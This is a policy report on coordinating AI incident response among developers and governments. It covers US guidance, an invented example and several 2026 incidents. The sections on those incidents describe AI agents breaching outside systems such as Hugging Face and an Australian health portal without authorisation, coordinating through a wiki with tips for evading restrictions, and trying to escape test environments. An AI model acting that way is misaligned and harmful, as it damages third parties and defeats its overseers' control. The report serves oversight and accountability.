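# Published procedures for coordinating responses to AI incidents among developers and governments

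## What is a shared incident-response procedure, and what does it mean to publish one?

A shared incident-response procedure is a set of rules that several organisations agree on in advance for responding when an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. The rules cover who tells whom, who decides, and what each organisation does. Publishing the procedure means making its text available to anyone. Responding to an incident often involves several organisations, because one company trained the model, another may run it, and a third may own the computer it damaged. Each company answers to its own government. The main candidates for adopting such rules are the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the governments that oversee them or whose citizens their systems could harm.

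### Incidents and near-misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its operator's limits, seriously enough to need a response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a sketch for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, divides the field into attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data, and cases where the system is the source of the trouble, through misuse or malfunction. Shared procedures for AI mostly concern the second category, since companies already have plans for break-ins and thefts.

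The narrower term "control incident" dates from October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary US guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US executive branch's current name for AI and implies nothing superhuman.) The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. If an attacker steers the agent through a hostile message hidden in a document, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the event falls outside the definition. This distinction is sensible for later analysis but hard to apply in the first hour, when the staff on duty usually can't tell whether an outsider steered the agent.

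A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. People disagree about whether the same rules should cover both. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OECD work that found that laws and databases differ on this point and on whether an incident requires actual harm. In one of the paper's cases, a platform for AI agents left a database exposed. The resulting harm rated 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, but an attacker who exploited the gap could have raised it to 4 or 5. A rule that counts only actual harm would exclude that case, and other companies with the same gap would not be warned.

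### Sharing, reporting and responding

People use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" almost interchangeably, and a brief of May 2026 tries to stop them: the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its distinctions come down to this:

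| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by the authorities | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, normally from company to authority | Depends on the case |
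| Parties | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and those affected |

A developer shares information when it tells its rivals about a new way to defeat safeguards. It reports an event when it files a notice with a regulator because the event met a legal definition. It responds to an incident when it cuts off an AI agent and calls the owner of the server the agent damaged.

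The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping information sharing among companies separate from mandatory reporting. It reasons that companies will tell their peers less if speaking frankly triggers a duty to report, that deadlines which assume a finished analysis of the cause produce bad reports, and that a legal duty to report does not ensure anyone can act on the report. The first reason is plausible, but it comes from the companies that such duties would bind, and the Forum's brief supports it with an argument about incentives rather than with cases. The Forum runs a sharing channel under a private agreement among its members and, according to the slides it showed at the NIST workshop, plays no part in mandatory reporting.

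The Forum describes response as mainly the job of the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams, with outsiders joining as needed. But *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) observes that developers' published safety policies concentrate on prevention. They set out when a company will tighten its own safeguards, but include very little about what others can expect from it once prevention has failed. In a crisis, companies and governments would then have their decisive conversations for the first time. A shared procedure is an attempt to have those conversations earlier. It mainly covers response, but it also uses notices from reporting and lessons from sharing.

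### What the rules have to settle

A shared incident-response procedure has to settle seven matters: what triggers it, whom to contact, the deadlines for notifying them, who can order a shutdown or restriction, how to handle evidence, when to tell the public, and how to review the incident afterwards.

Harm often happens too late or too far out of sight to be a good trigger for a response. A developer may discover that someone has copied its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and never see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues would therefore start the response before harm is confirmed if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They name help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, and loss of developer control. They applied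 their eight criteria to ten documented cases and found that five warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no action. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events clearly caused by AI. The three cases that warranted no action included an alleged ricin plot, which the team had chosen as a near miss. Because the team chose both the criteria and the cases, the exercise is better for finding faults in the scheme than for showing that it works.

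People must also be able to check quickly whether a trigger has been met. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado point to the EU AI Act's category of infringements of fundamental-rights obligations, which nobody can test on the spot. They suggest that rule-writers agree on measurable proxies beforehand.

The US agencies advise developers to open a channel through which outsiders can report problems to them. A procedure also needs to give the developer a way to contact outsiders, because an incident may harm a party the developer doesn't know. A notification deadline is the time allowed between learning of an incident and telling a named party. To address the Forum's concern about hasty analysis, the rules can require the basic facts within hours and the cause once it is known.

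The power to stop a system is harder to assign. An executive can order a shutdown inside one company, but nobody can order one between companies, or between a company and a foreign government, unless a law or an agreement provides for it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes standing groups with playbooks for cutting network access and revoking permissions, an owner assigned to each response before any incident, and escalation to the US National Security Council in the most serious cases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes matching each party's duties to its role and resources, so that a business using a model would keep operating records and report problems to the developer. Neither proposal is in force. In November 2026, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future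 work.

The US guidance asks developers to keep model weights and logs and to share timelines and transcripts with affected parties' responders, according to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review. According to the same summary, the agencies do not address legal privilege, the rule that lets a company withhold investigations done under its lawyers. A developer could therefore follow the guidance on keeping evidence but disclose little of it.

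The agencies recommend public disclosure "where appropriate, as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This wording lets the developer decide whether disclosure is appropriate and how early it is feasible. A firmer rule would set a deadline. The review raises a similar choice between a developer's report on itself and a report by someone whom none of the parties employs.

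### Degrees of openness

A procedure's text can be public, restricted to members, or classified. The US guidance is public and marked TLP:CLEAR, which lets recipients share it without restriction. A members-only text circulates among the organisations that signed it. A classified text is restricted to people with a security clearance, and anyone who leaks it may go to prison.

Many arrangements are partly public and partly restricted. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's published guidance on incident response refers to a protocol for sharing information about significant events. Anyone can learn that the protocol exists, but only the Government of Canada may read what officials have agreed to in it. Mengesha suggests a registry in which the invented scenarios would be widely available, but each organisation's planned response would be shared only with the other responders and a public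 authority. An open procedure can also have a closed annex for duty officers' telephone numbers or the exact readings that trigger an alarm.

Publishing the procedure is also different from publishing details of an incident. A rule that developers must warn the owner of an affected server within two hours can be public even if no owner is ever named. A company can also publish a detailed, candid account of one incident and have no written rules for the next. Australia has a public rule designed to protect private information. The limited use obligation in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) prevents anything an organisation volunteers to that agency about a cyber incident from being used for regulatory purposes. This is a safe harbour, a legal promise that information shared under set conditions will not count against whoever shared it, and it works better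 if companies can read it before they have an incident to report.

### Degrees of adoption

"Adopting" a procedure can mean at least four things. An organisation that endorses a procedure approves of it publicly but takes on no obligations. One that signs it accepts the rules as its own. Rehearsing it goes further, because a drill tests whether the telephone number works and whether the person who answers has the authority to act. NIST is considering tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The strongest form of adoption is following the procedure even when this goes against the organisation's own interests, such as by halting a valuable training run or admitting a mistake to a competitor.

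A signed commitment binds a developer only to what its wording requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the published framework of the developer xAI, under which the company "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat "if we determine it is warranted". xAI could comply with this wording without ever notifying anyone. To strengthen such commitments, Mengesha proposes bonds that an organisation would forfeit if its declared trigger occurred and it failed to act. No developer can demonstrate the fourth degree until an incident has tested it.

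### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose Larch, an imaginary developer in California, has signed a published procedure with its main competitors and with the governments of the United States, Japan and Australia. During a test, one of its AI agents enters a server in Sydney. The server belongs to Moor, an imaginary freight company in Osaka that has not signed the procedure.

At 2 a.m. on Saturday, an alarm alerts Larch's duty engineer that the agent is active on a machine outside the test. Under the procedure, any action on a system that Larch does not control is a trigger, so she does not need proof of harm. She stops the run, pauses other runs of the same model and copies the logs before anyone rebuilds the machines. Without written rules, she would first have to decide whether this counts as an incident, and then whether she may stop an expensive run on her own authority or should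 wake an executive who would rather wait until morning.

The procedure requires Larch to tell Moor by the second hour. It is Saturday evening in Osaka when a stranger calls to say that his company's AI has broken into a Moor server, and asks Moor to disconnect it. The call sounds like fraud, but Moor's security staff have read the published procedure and know what a genuine notice contains. They call back on the number that Larch lists publicly, then take the server off the network and leave its disk untouched. Without the procedure, they may well hang up. Or they may find the intruder themselves, blame a criminal gang or a foreign state, and wipe the server to get the freight moving again, which would destroy half the evidence.

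In the sixth hour, Larch sends the three governments the same short notice covering what happened, where, and whether it has stopped, with the cause to follow. The Australian copy goes to the Signals Directorate, which has made a promise about the regulatory use of such notices. The Australians ask Larch to keep all its agents off outside networks for now. The procedure allows a signatory government to impose such a restriction for 48 hours, so Larch complies first and disputes it afterwards. Without the procedure, Larch's lawyers would be choosing which government to call first, wondering whether a frank answer to one could become evidence in another country, and negotiating without agreed terms over a request with no clear legal standing.

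Twelve hours in, the other developers receive a technical warning that leaves out Moor's name, and they check their own tests. Without a rule, the warning would depend on Larch telling its rivals about its own weakness, and Larch would have less to lose by staying silent. On the third day, Larch and Moor publish a joint statement. An outside reviewer gets the logs and has sixty days to report. Without an agreed date or reviewer, whoever spoke first would shape the public account, and Larch would decide whether anyone outside saw the logs.

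The alarm and the engineer ended the intrusion, which a good internal plan would have been enough to achieve. The shared rules helped with the decisions between organisations. Even so, the timetable may be too slow. According to MeriTalk, participants at the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

### The basic case for publishing, and against

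The Moor case is the best argument for publishing the procedure. Nobody can predict every company that a wandering agent might reach, so a procedure shared only among members leaves most potential victims unprepared. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the US guidance leaves victims exposed. The agencies do ask developers to notify affected parties, but they wrote the guidance mainly for those who train and test agents. Publication also lets outsiders check compliance. A journalist or legislator who knows that the limit was two hours can compare it with the time of the call.

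Mengesha also draws on experimental games modelled on climate change, in which cooperation collapses when players don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies. Mengesha infers that developers who cannot see one another's intended responses will likewise underinvest. This is an extrapolation, because the games, as described, hid the threshold and not the other players' plans. The argument also supports showing the plans to other responders, but a text shared only among members would do that just as well as a published one.

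One argument against publishing a procedure is that adversaries can use it. Anyone who knows that Larch pauses every run after contact with an outside server could fake such a contact to force a pause, and a fraudster can copy the form of the notice. A closed annex can keep telephone numbers and alarm settings secret, but putting the main rules there would hide them from Moor as well.

The other objection is that a published rule fixes choices before anyone knows enough to make them well. Mengesha, who favours disclosure, grants that badly set triggers do damage: false alarms reduce credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed incidents let harm build up. A developer that later loosens a public threshold, even for good technical reasons, will look as if it is backing out. Mengesha also suspects that companies keep their rules ambiguous to preserve bargaining power with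 regulators and competitors. The Frontier Model Forum expects the norms now taking shape to be hard to revise once a major incident forces decisions under pressure, and concludes that the field should get the design right from the start. Someone who doubts that anyone yet knows the right design could agree that the norms will be hard to revise and therefore prefer to wait.

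## How were the AI incidents of 2026 handled without a shared procedure?

The real incidents of 2026 were handled less smoothly than the invented one at Larch. AI agents from OpenAI used a little-visited German wiki to pass messages to one another from May, and entered an Australian government portal in June. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and Reuters reported a fourth case in September. No shared procedure covered these incidents, so companies, victims and governments worked out what to do as they went along.

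The Hugging Face dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Most of the dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges these messages into a timeline. Dates for Australian cases are given in local time.

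| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Government told | Public told | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; date of any notice from OpenAI unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, as the affected party | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
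| DseWiki, a German programming wiki (OpenAI) | From May | Unknown, but weeks before September | Unknown | Unknown | Early September | Outside researchers |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | About the start of October | Unknown | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours, as the affected party | By 6 October | Unknown |

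### Two companies, each with half the evidence

Hugging Face itself caught and contained the July attack. On 16 July, it published a notice saying that an autonomous AI agent was responsible and that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had received an alert.

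OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd behaviour by agents in a test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When they contacted Hugging Face again, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. OpenAI accepted that its agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next.

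OpenAI gave notice quickly once it understood what had happened, and most of the delay came before that. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the agents' cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that an internal software store had been thoroughly compromised. They took it offline, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that its incident-response leaders did not realize at the time that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the failure to act on such signals as a main finding of the company's report.

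A carefully worded written trigger might have helped here. Larch's engineer had to stop the run when an agent acted on a system outside the company's control. That rule would probably not have applied on 27 June, because the responders had linked the alert to activity inside OpenAI's research network. A rule that also covered near-misses, such as the unauthorised internet access in May, would have been more likely to help.

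The software store ran on a JFrog product, and OpenAI reported the flaw in it to JFrog on 6 July, the day after finding the compromise. Security teams have well-established customs for reporting a flaw to the company that makes the software, but no comparable custom for telling an unrelated organization that their AI agent has been inside its systems. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI needed JFrog's repair for its own protection, but OpenAI's staff could clearly act quickly when they knew whom to tell and what to say.

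### Eighty-three days in Australia

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, operates a portal where researchers look up health statistics. An OpenAI agent with a research task on medical spending entered it without authorisation early on 19 June and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs that the company began after the Hugging Face case. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (Counting from 18 June, the date in the United States when the breach occurred, gives 84.)

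The email went to a public mailbox for tips about security flaws, where Services Australia's staff first saw it about 35 hours later during a daily check. After the weekend, on 15 September, they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline. The Directorate helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, but it was not until 22 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute both heard about the incident on 19 September. The same day, a ministerial staffer asked whether anyone had involved the Institute and warned that people would want to know when it was told.

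Officials also had to improvise on publicity, because nobody had settled in advance whether the developer or the victim could decide when to go public. OpenAI had begun to disclose other cases on its own timetable, and a minister's office learned of this from news reports. The agency's head of information security then planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement.

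Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, he objects to both the lateness of the notice and the channel it came through. He also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said at first that the agents' contacts with three other sites appeared to be normal, but the tabled documents later indicated that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

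### What the October hearing established

On 6 October, a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, after Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon apologised for OpenAI's conduct and said the delay between August and September occurred because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He now thought it better to notify people even when the information was partial. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

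That admission matters for any procedure that relies on victims to raise the alarm. Hugging Face, a technology company with a capable security team, noticed its intruder within days, but Services Australia noticed nothing for almost three months. A victim like Services Australia may get no warning other than the developer's notice.

Kwon's second reason for the poor handling was that OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts instead of approaching ministers. He told the committee that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary notices and should have consulted more people about it, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened. It had also started to monitor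 training in real time, which Kwon said had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that the company had searched for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. He said it would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it did find one. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting. The tabled documents have since confirmed much of the Medicare chronology, but Orr's statement is based on Anthropic's search of its own records, and his promise to notify the authorities is still untested.

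### Finding the other victims

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It found many of the incidents by reviewing its own records back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The week before the hearing, the company said it was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few victims could afford such a search, and none has the developer's records.

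An outside group called the Nightingale Collective found other traces without OpenAI's help. It documented thousands of DseWiki edits in which agents shared answers to tasks and tips for evading restrictions. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. The wiki's moderators had been deleting the pages since June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site, which suggests that the company had found the problem before the public heard of it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had kept quiet because the episode was similar to ones it had already shared. That reasoning does nothing for the wiki's owner, though it may be a reasonable way to decide what to publish about a model's behaviour in general.

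Researchers then looked for the same agents elsewhere and found close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built, and more than 100 messages about an Iowa cancer statistics task on simple text-sharing sites, according to Fortune (2026). At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single news page tens of thousands of times, and these requests wrote one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. The teacher who built the wiki is unlikely to have signed a procedure for AI incidents or to know that one exists.

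The largest figure in circulation comes from unnamed sources cited in *Scoop*, a report for Axios (Mills, 2026). They say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. The sources were counting steps by models that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including both failed and successful attempts, in both internal tests and real-world events. In some of the tests, staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused real-world harm.

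The large volume of runs explains much of the number. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 700,000 runs would yield about 10,000 attempts. Many of these events would not count as AI incidents in the sense used here, since nobody outside the test needed to respond. The 100 or so organisations that OpenAI notified are a better guide to how often a developer has had to contact outsiders, although that number depends on what the company's review has found so far.

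### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI led the Hugging Face investigation and chose the outsiders who took part in it. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that can bring findings under legal privilege. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the risks of AI models, to examine how the agents behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were pressing for details by 24 July, when OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Rivals running similar tests did not get the full account until the report came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement.

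METR and Redwood published a 91-page review on the same day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Those dates leave out the warnings of May and June and the week in which OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened. The review is therefore valuable on how some 1,200 agents came to cooperate, but it was not set up to examine who should have told whom. On that question, the public depends largely on OpenAI's account of its own conduct, along with what Hugging Face and some anonymous sources have said.

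The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and the company could redact non-public information. They could quote only thirty passages of the agents' written reasoning word for word and had to paraphrase the rest. They used AI models to analyse the material because there was far too much for people to read, and warned that this might have distorted the results. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes these conditions in a study of the Hugging Face and wiki cases. Simon, a researcher at Microsoft Security who has spent years on communication in disasters, notes that the full transcripts remain sealed.

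The Nightingale Collective had easier access to evidence because anyone can read a wiki's edit history. How much outsiders learned about each case therefore depended on where the agents happened to leave traces. A procedure could make this less arbitrary by specifying what a developer must preserve, who may inspect it and which period the inspection covers.

### One company's framework and everyone else

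Simon's paper is mostly about the agents' behaviour, but he also argues that both incidents exposed a failure to coordinate among the organisations responsible for them. The public learned of the incidents late and unevenly, and OpenAI acknowledged that no agreed standard governed the disclosure of such behaviour. It then published a proposed disclosure framework. In Simon's view, one organisation's own rules are no substitute for a standard adopted by all the organisations an incident affects. He calls for a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence, and agreed terms for giving independent investigators access to it.

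His model is the standard operating procedure that emergency responders write together before a disaster. He helped develop one for Israeli and Jordanian responders, who practiced responding to a simulated earthquake across their border. In an exercise he ran, a team using social media located 95.45% of the simulated casualties, while a team using conventional methods located 86.36%. These percentages match 21 and 19 out of 22 casualties, so the difference may have been two people. The exercise tested a communication channel and did not compare a shared procedure with separate ones. It also involved no company with a reason to withhold information.

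The events in Australia support Simon's distinction better than the exercise does. Over three weeks, OpenAI was publishing cases on its own timetable, Services Australia wanted a veto over publication, and Anthropic was promising notice within days. Each position was defensible, but nobody could have followed all three at once. However quickly OpenAI sends a notice under its framework, it also cannot make a government agency check its mailbox or decide which officials should hear next.

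### Which delays could a shared procedure have shortened?

In the Medicare case, 97 days passed between the breach and the public announcement. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of them. It then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and the Australian government took another 14 to tell the public. A notification deadline could not have shortened the first period, because a developer cannot report a breach it has not noticed. A rule requiring developers to report the basic facts within hours of noticing a breach would have removed nearly all of the second period, and a named contact on the Australian side would have shortened the third.

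Those 29 days mattered, even though the impact of the breach was low, because anyone else who found the flaw in the portal could have used it. OpenAI knew about the flaw from 12 August at the latest, but the government did not know until Services Australia read the email on 11 September. The flaw stayed open until staff took the site offline on 15 September.

In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, most of the delay came before detection. Eight days passed between the first intrusion and the alert at OpenAI, which notified Hugging Face roughly a day later. Better monitoring or an earlier decision to stop the tests would have helped, but a notification deadline would have made almost no difference.

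Shared rules might still help with late detection. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the two companies may already have had enough evidence between them to identify the agents, depending on when Hugging Face came across the name of the OpenAI server. If victims had a standard way to send such clues to every frontier developer, OpenAI might have recognised its own server up to three days sooner. Its agents gained further control over its internal systems on 19 July. The Hugging Face case also prompted OpenAI to review old runs, which is how it found the Medicare breach, and led Anthropic to search hundreds of millions of transcripts. A rule requiring developers to warn one another about near-misses could have started those searches earlier.

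In the New South Wales case, by contrast, OpenAI gave notice within 48 hours without a shared procedure, using its own alarm and its own new policy. But by then it had been dealing with Australian officials for weeks and was about to face a parliamentary committee, so it knew whom to call and had strong reason to call quickly.

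## Which response procedures have been published, and whom do they bind?

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA (the US agency that defends civilian networks) published ten "key practices" for developers to follow when their AI agents act outside their limits. No developer has to follow them. The other published procedures are no more binding. CISA, an industry coalition and Japan's AI Safety Institute have each published voluntary guidance, and OpenAI has published a framework that applies only to OpenAI.

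### What the agencies ask developers to do

The ten practices cover five stages of an incident: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The first seven concern work inside the developer's organisation, and their technical advice is essentially to limit what agents can reach, watch them closely and be able to stop them fast. The agencies also want developers to write down how they would respond to defined scenarios, and to hold drills that rehearse reporting as well as containment. They recommend that outside auditors check the controls, and that senior leaders be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run or test starts or resumes.

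The recovery practice might have made a difference at OpenAI in July. As the National Law Review summarises it, a developer should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did, and record its decision to restart and the risk it is accepting. If someone had had to write down why it was safe to restart the tests after the internal software store was compromised, they would have had to say what had got into it, though their answer could still have been wrong.

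The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server, but a control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might make an unauthorised payment, contact outsiders it was not supposed to contact, or operate machinery in a way nobody approved.

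A control incident also does not have to affect anyone outside the developer. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. Under this definition, that would have counted as at least a near-miss and arguably a full control incident.

It is less clear how much a developer should do about such an event. The agencies note that some of the practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, but they leave a common severity score to future work and for now ask each developer to set its own criteria. Two developers could therefore rate the same event differently, and the one with the more lenient scale would have fewer incidents to report. Larch's trigger, in the invented case, was cruder but harder to manipulate.

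### Whom to tell, and how soon

The last three practices deal with affected parties, governments and the public. According to the National Law Review, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the agent's final target. For example, the owner of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board would have a good claim to a notice because the agents exploited the site, even though the owner is not known to have lost any secrets.

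Developers should also share what they learn with the other companies that help build, test and host a model. Parnes recounts that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. Neither company could have reliably corrected that mistake without hearing the other's side.

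The agencies advise developers to first make any reports to government that the law requires, including any to CISA and law enforcement. Developers should then volunteer information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI, which is NIST's AI centre, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. A voluntary report should concentrate on what the agent did without approval and why. An ordinary breach report would identify the affected server and its flaw, which is enough to repair the server but does little to help another developer whose agents may soon behave the same way.

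According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA in November 2026, because a wider rule for critical infrastructure was still awaiting White House approval. Private developers therefore had no legal duty to report to CISA, though other statutes impose duties of their own.

The wording on public disclosure is loose, and readers have already interpreted it differently. The Vanguard USA reports it as disclosure "where appropriate", while the lawyers' summary in the National Law Review describes developers as sharing publicly "when and where required". Under the lawyers' version, the tenth practice would add nothing, because a developer would publish only what the law already required.

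Neither account gives a deadline in hours for any of the three practices. This is a serious weakness, because a company that waited as long as OpenAI did over Medicare could say that it had notified the affected party, as the agencies advise, once it was sure of the facts. Both accounts also name only American government bodies. Services Australia would have been due a notice as the portal's owner, but nothing in either account would have led OpenAI to call the Australian Signals Directorate or Australia's AI Safety Institute.

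### The objection on behalf of victims

Parnes thinks that the agencies wrote for the wrong readers. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents between July and October 2026, and he puts the true number at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, yet those who train and test agents are the main audience that the agencies name. (They add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents.)

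Parnes is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, so he has a commercial interest in persuading ordinary companies that they need protection from agents. Several of the ten measures he recommends to them, such as tracking every agent's credentials and keeping audit logs for longer, are the sort of thing security vendors sell. The larger of his two counts is also his own tally. But his basic observation about who got hurt doesn't depend on his totals, and it agrees with the public record of the Hugging Face, Medicare and wiki cases.

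Guidance addressed to developers can still protect victims. The agencies ask that victims be notified, a request Parnes himself cites, and they ask developers to patch or report any flaw that an agent exploited. Patching or reporting the flaw would have helped Services Australia most, because its portal stayed vulnerable for almost three months.

The agencies leave open how the victim will receive the notice, recognise it as genuine and know what to do next. Parnes advises companies to make themselves easy for developers to find, and to write notification terms into their contracts with every vendor that supplies them with agents. Being easy to find would have helped Services Australia, where the warning sat unread in a public mailbox. Contract terms help only customers, so they would not have helped Hugging Face or the teacher whose chemistry wiki filled up with agents' messages, since neither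 had bought the agents involved.

He also points out that a victim's evidence may expire before the notice arrives. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, and if the notice comes after that, only the developer has a record of what happened. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted. In the Medicare case, if Services Australia had kept its logs for exactly 90 days, those from the morning of the breach would have lasted until 17 September, only two days after staff confirmed the flaw. This is a better argument for a fixed deadline than most, because it gives a reason for choosing a particular length.

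Parnes notes that the agencies tell developers to revoke stolen credentials under the developers' own control, which leaves victims to cancel their own passwords and access keys. Victims need to know that an agent has their credentials before they can cancel them, so a one-line warning within hours is more useful for this purpose than a full report a month later.

Parnes also objects that the definition of a control incident leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked. The owner of a damaged server needs a warning just as much in those cases. An existing cybersecurity duty may cover them in some countries. A shared procedure could cover them more simply if it applied whenever an outsider was harmed and left it to the investigation to determine who steered the agent.

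### Earlier US work, and what comes next

The Key Practices are the latest step in US work that first focused on attacks on AI systems. In June 2024, CISA ran a tabletop exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry talked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. In January 2025, it published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily report attacks on AI systems and flaws in them to the agency, and what the agency may do with the information. Both focused mainly on protecting AI systems. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to add AI to its existing incident response doctrine because, as Raunak and Cihon quote it, "prudent planning" would limit the damage to critical services if AI systems failed.

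NIST took up that task with a workshop on 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants. By then the agenda covered harm caused by AI systems as much as attacks on them. NIST's programme lists speakers from Google, Amazon Web Services, the Frontier Model Forum and Japan's AI Safety Institute, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. A panel on roles and responsibilities in the era of AI agents included an employee of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months later.

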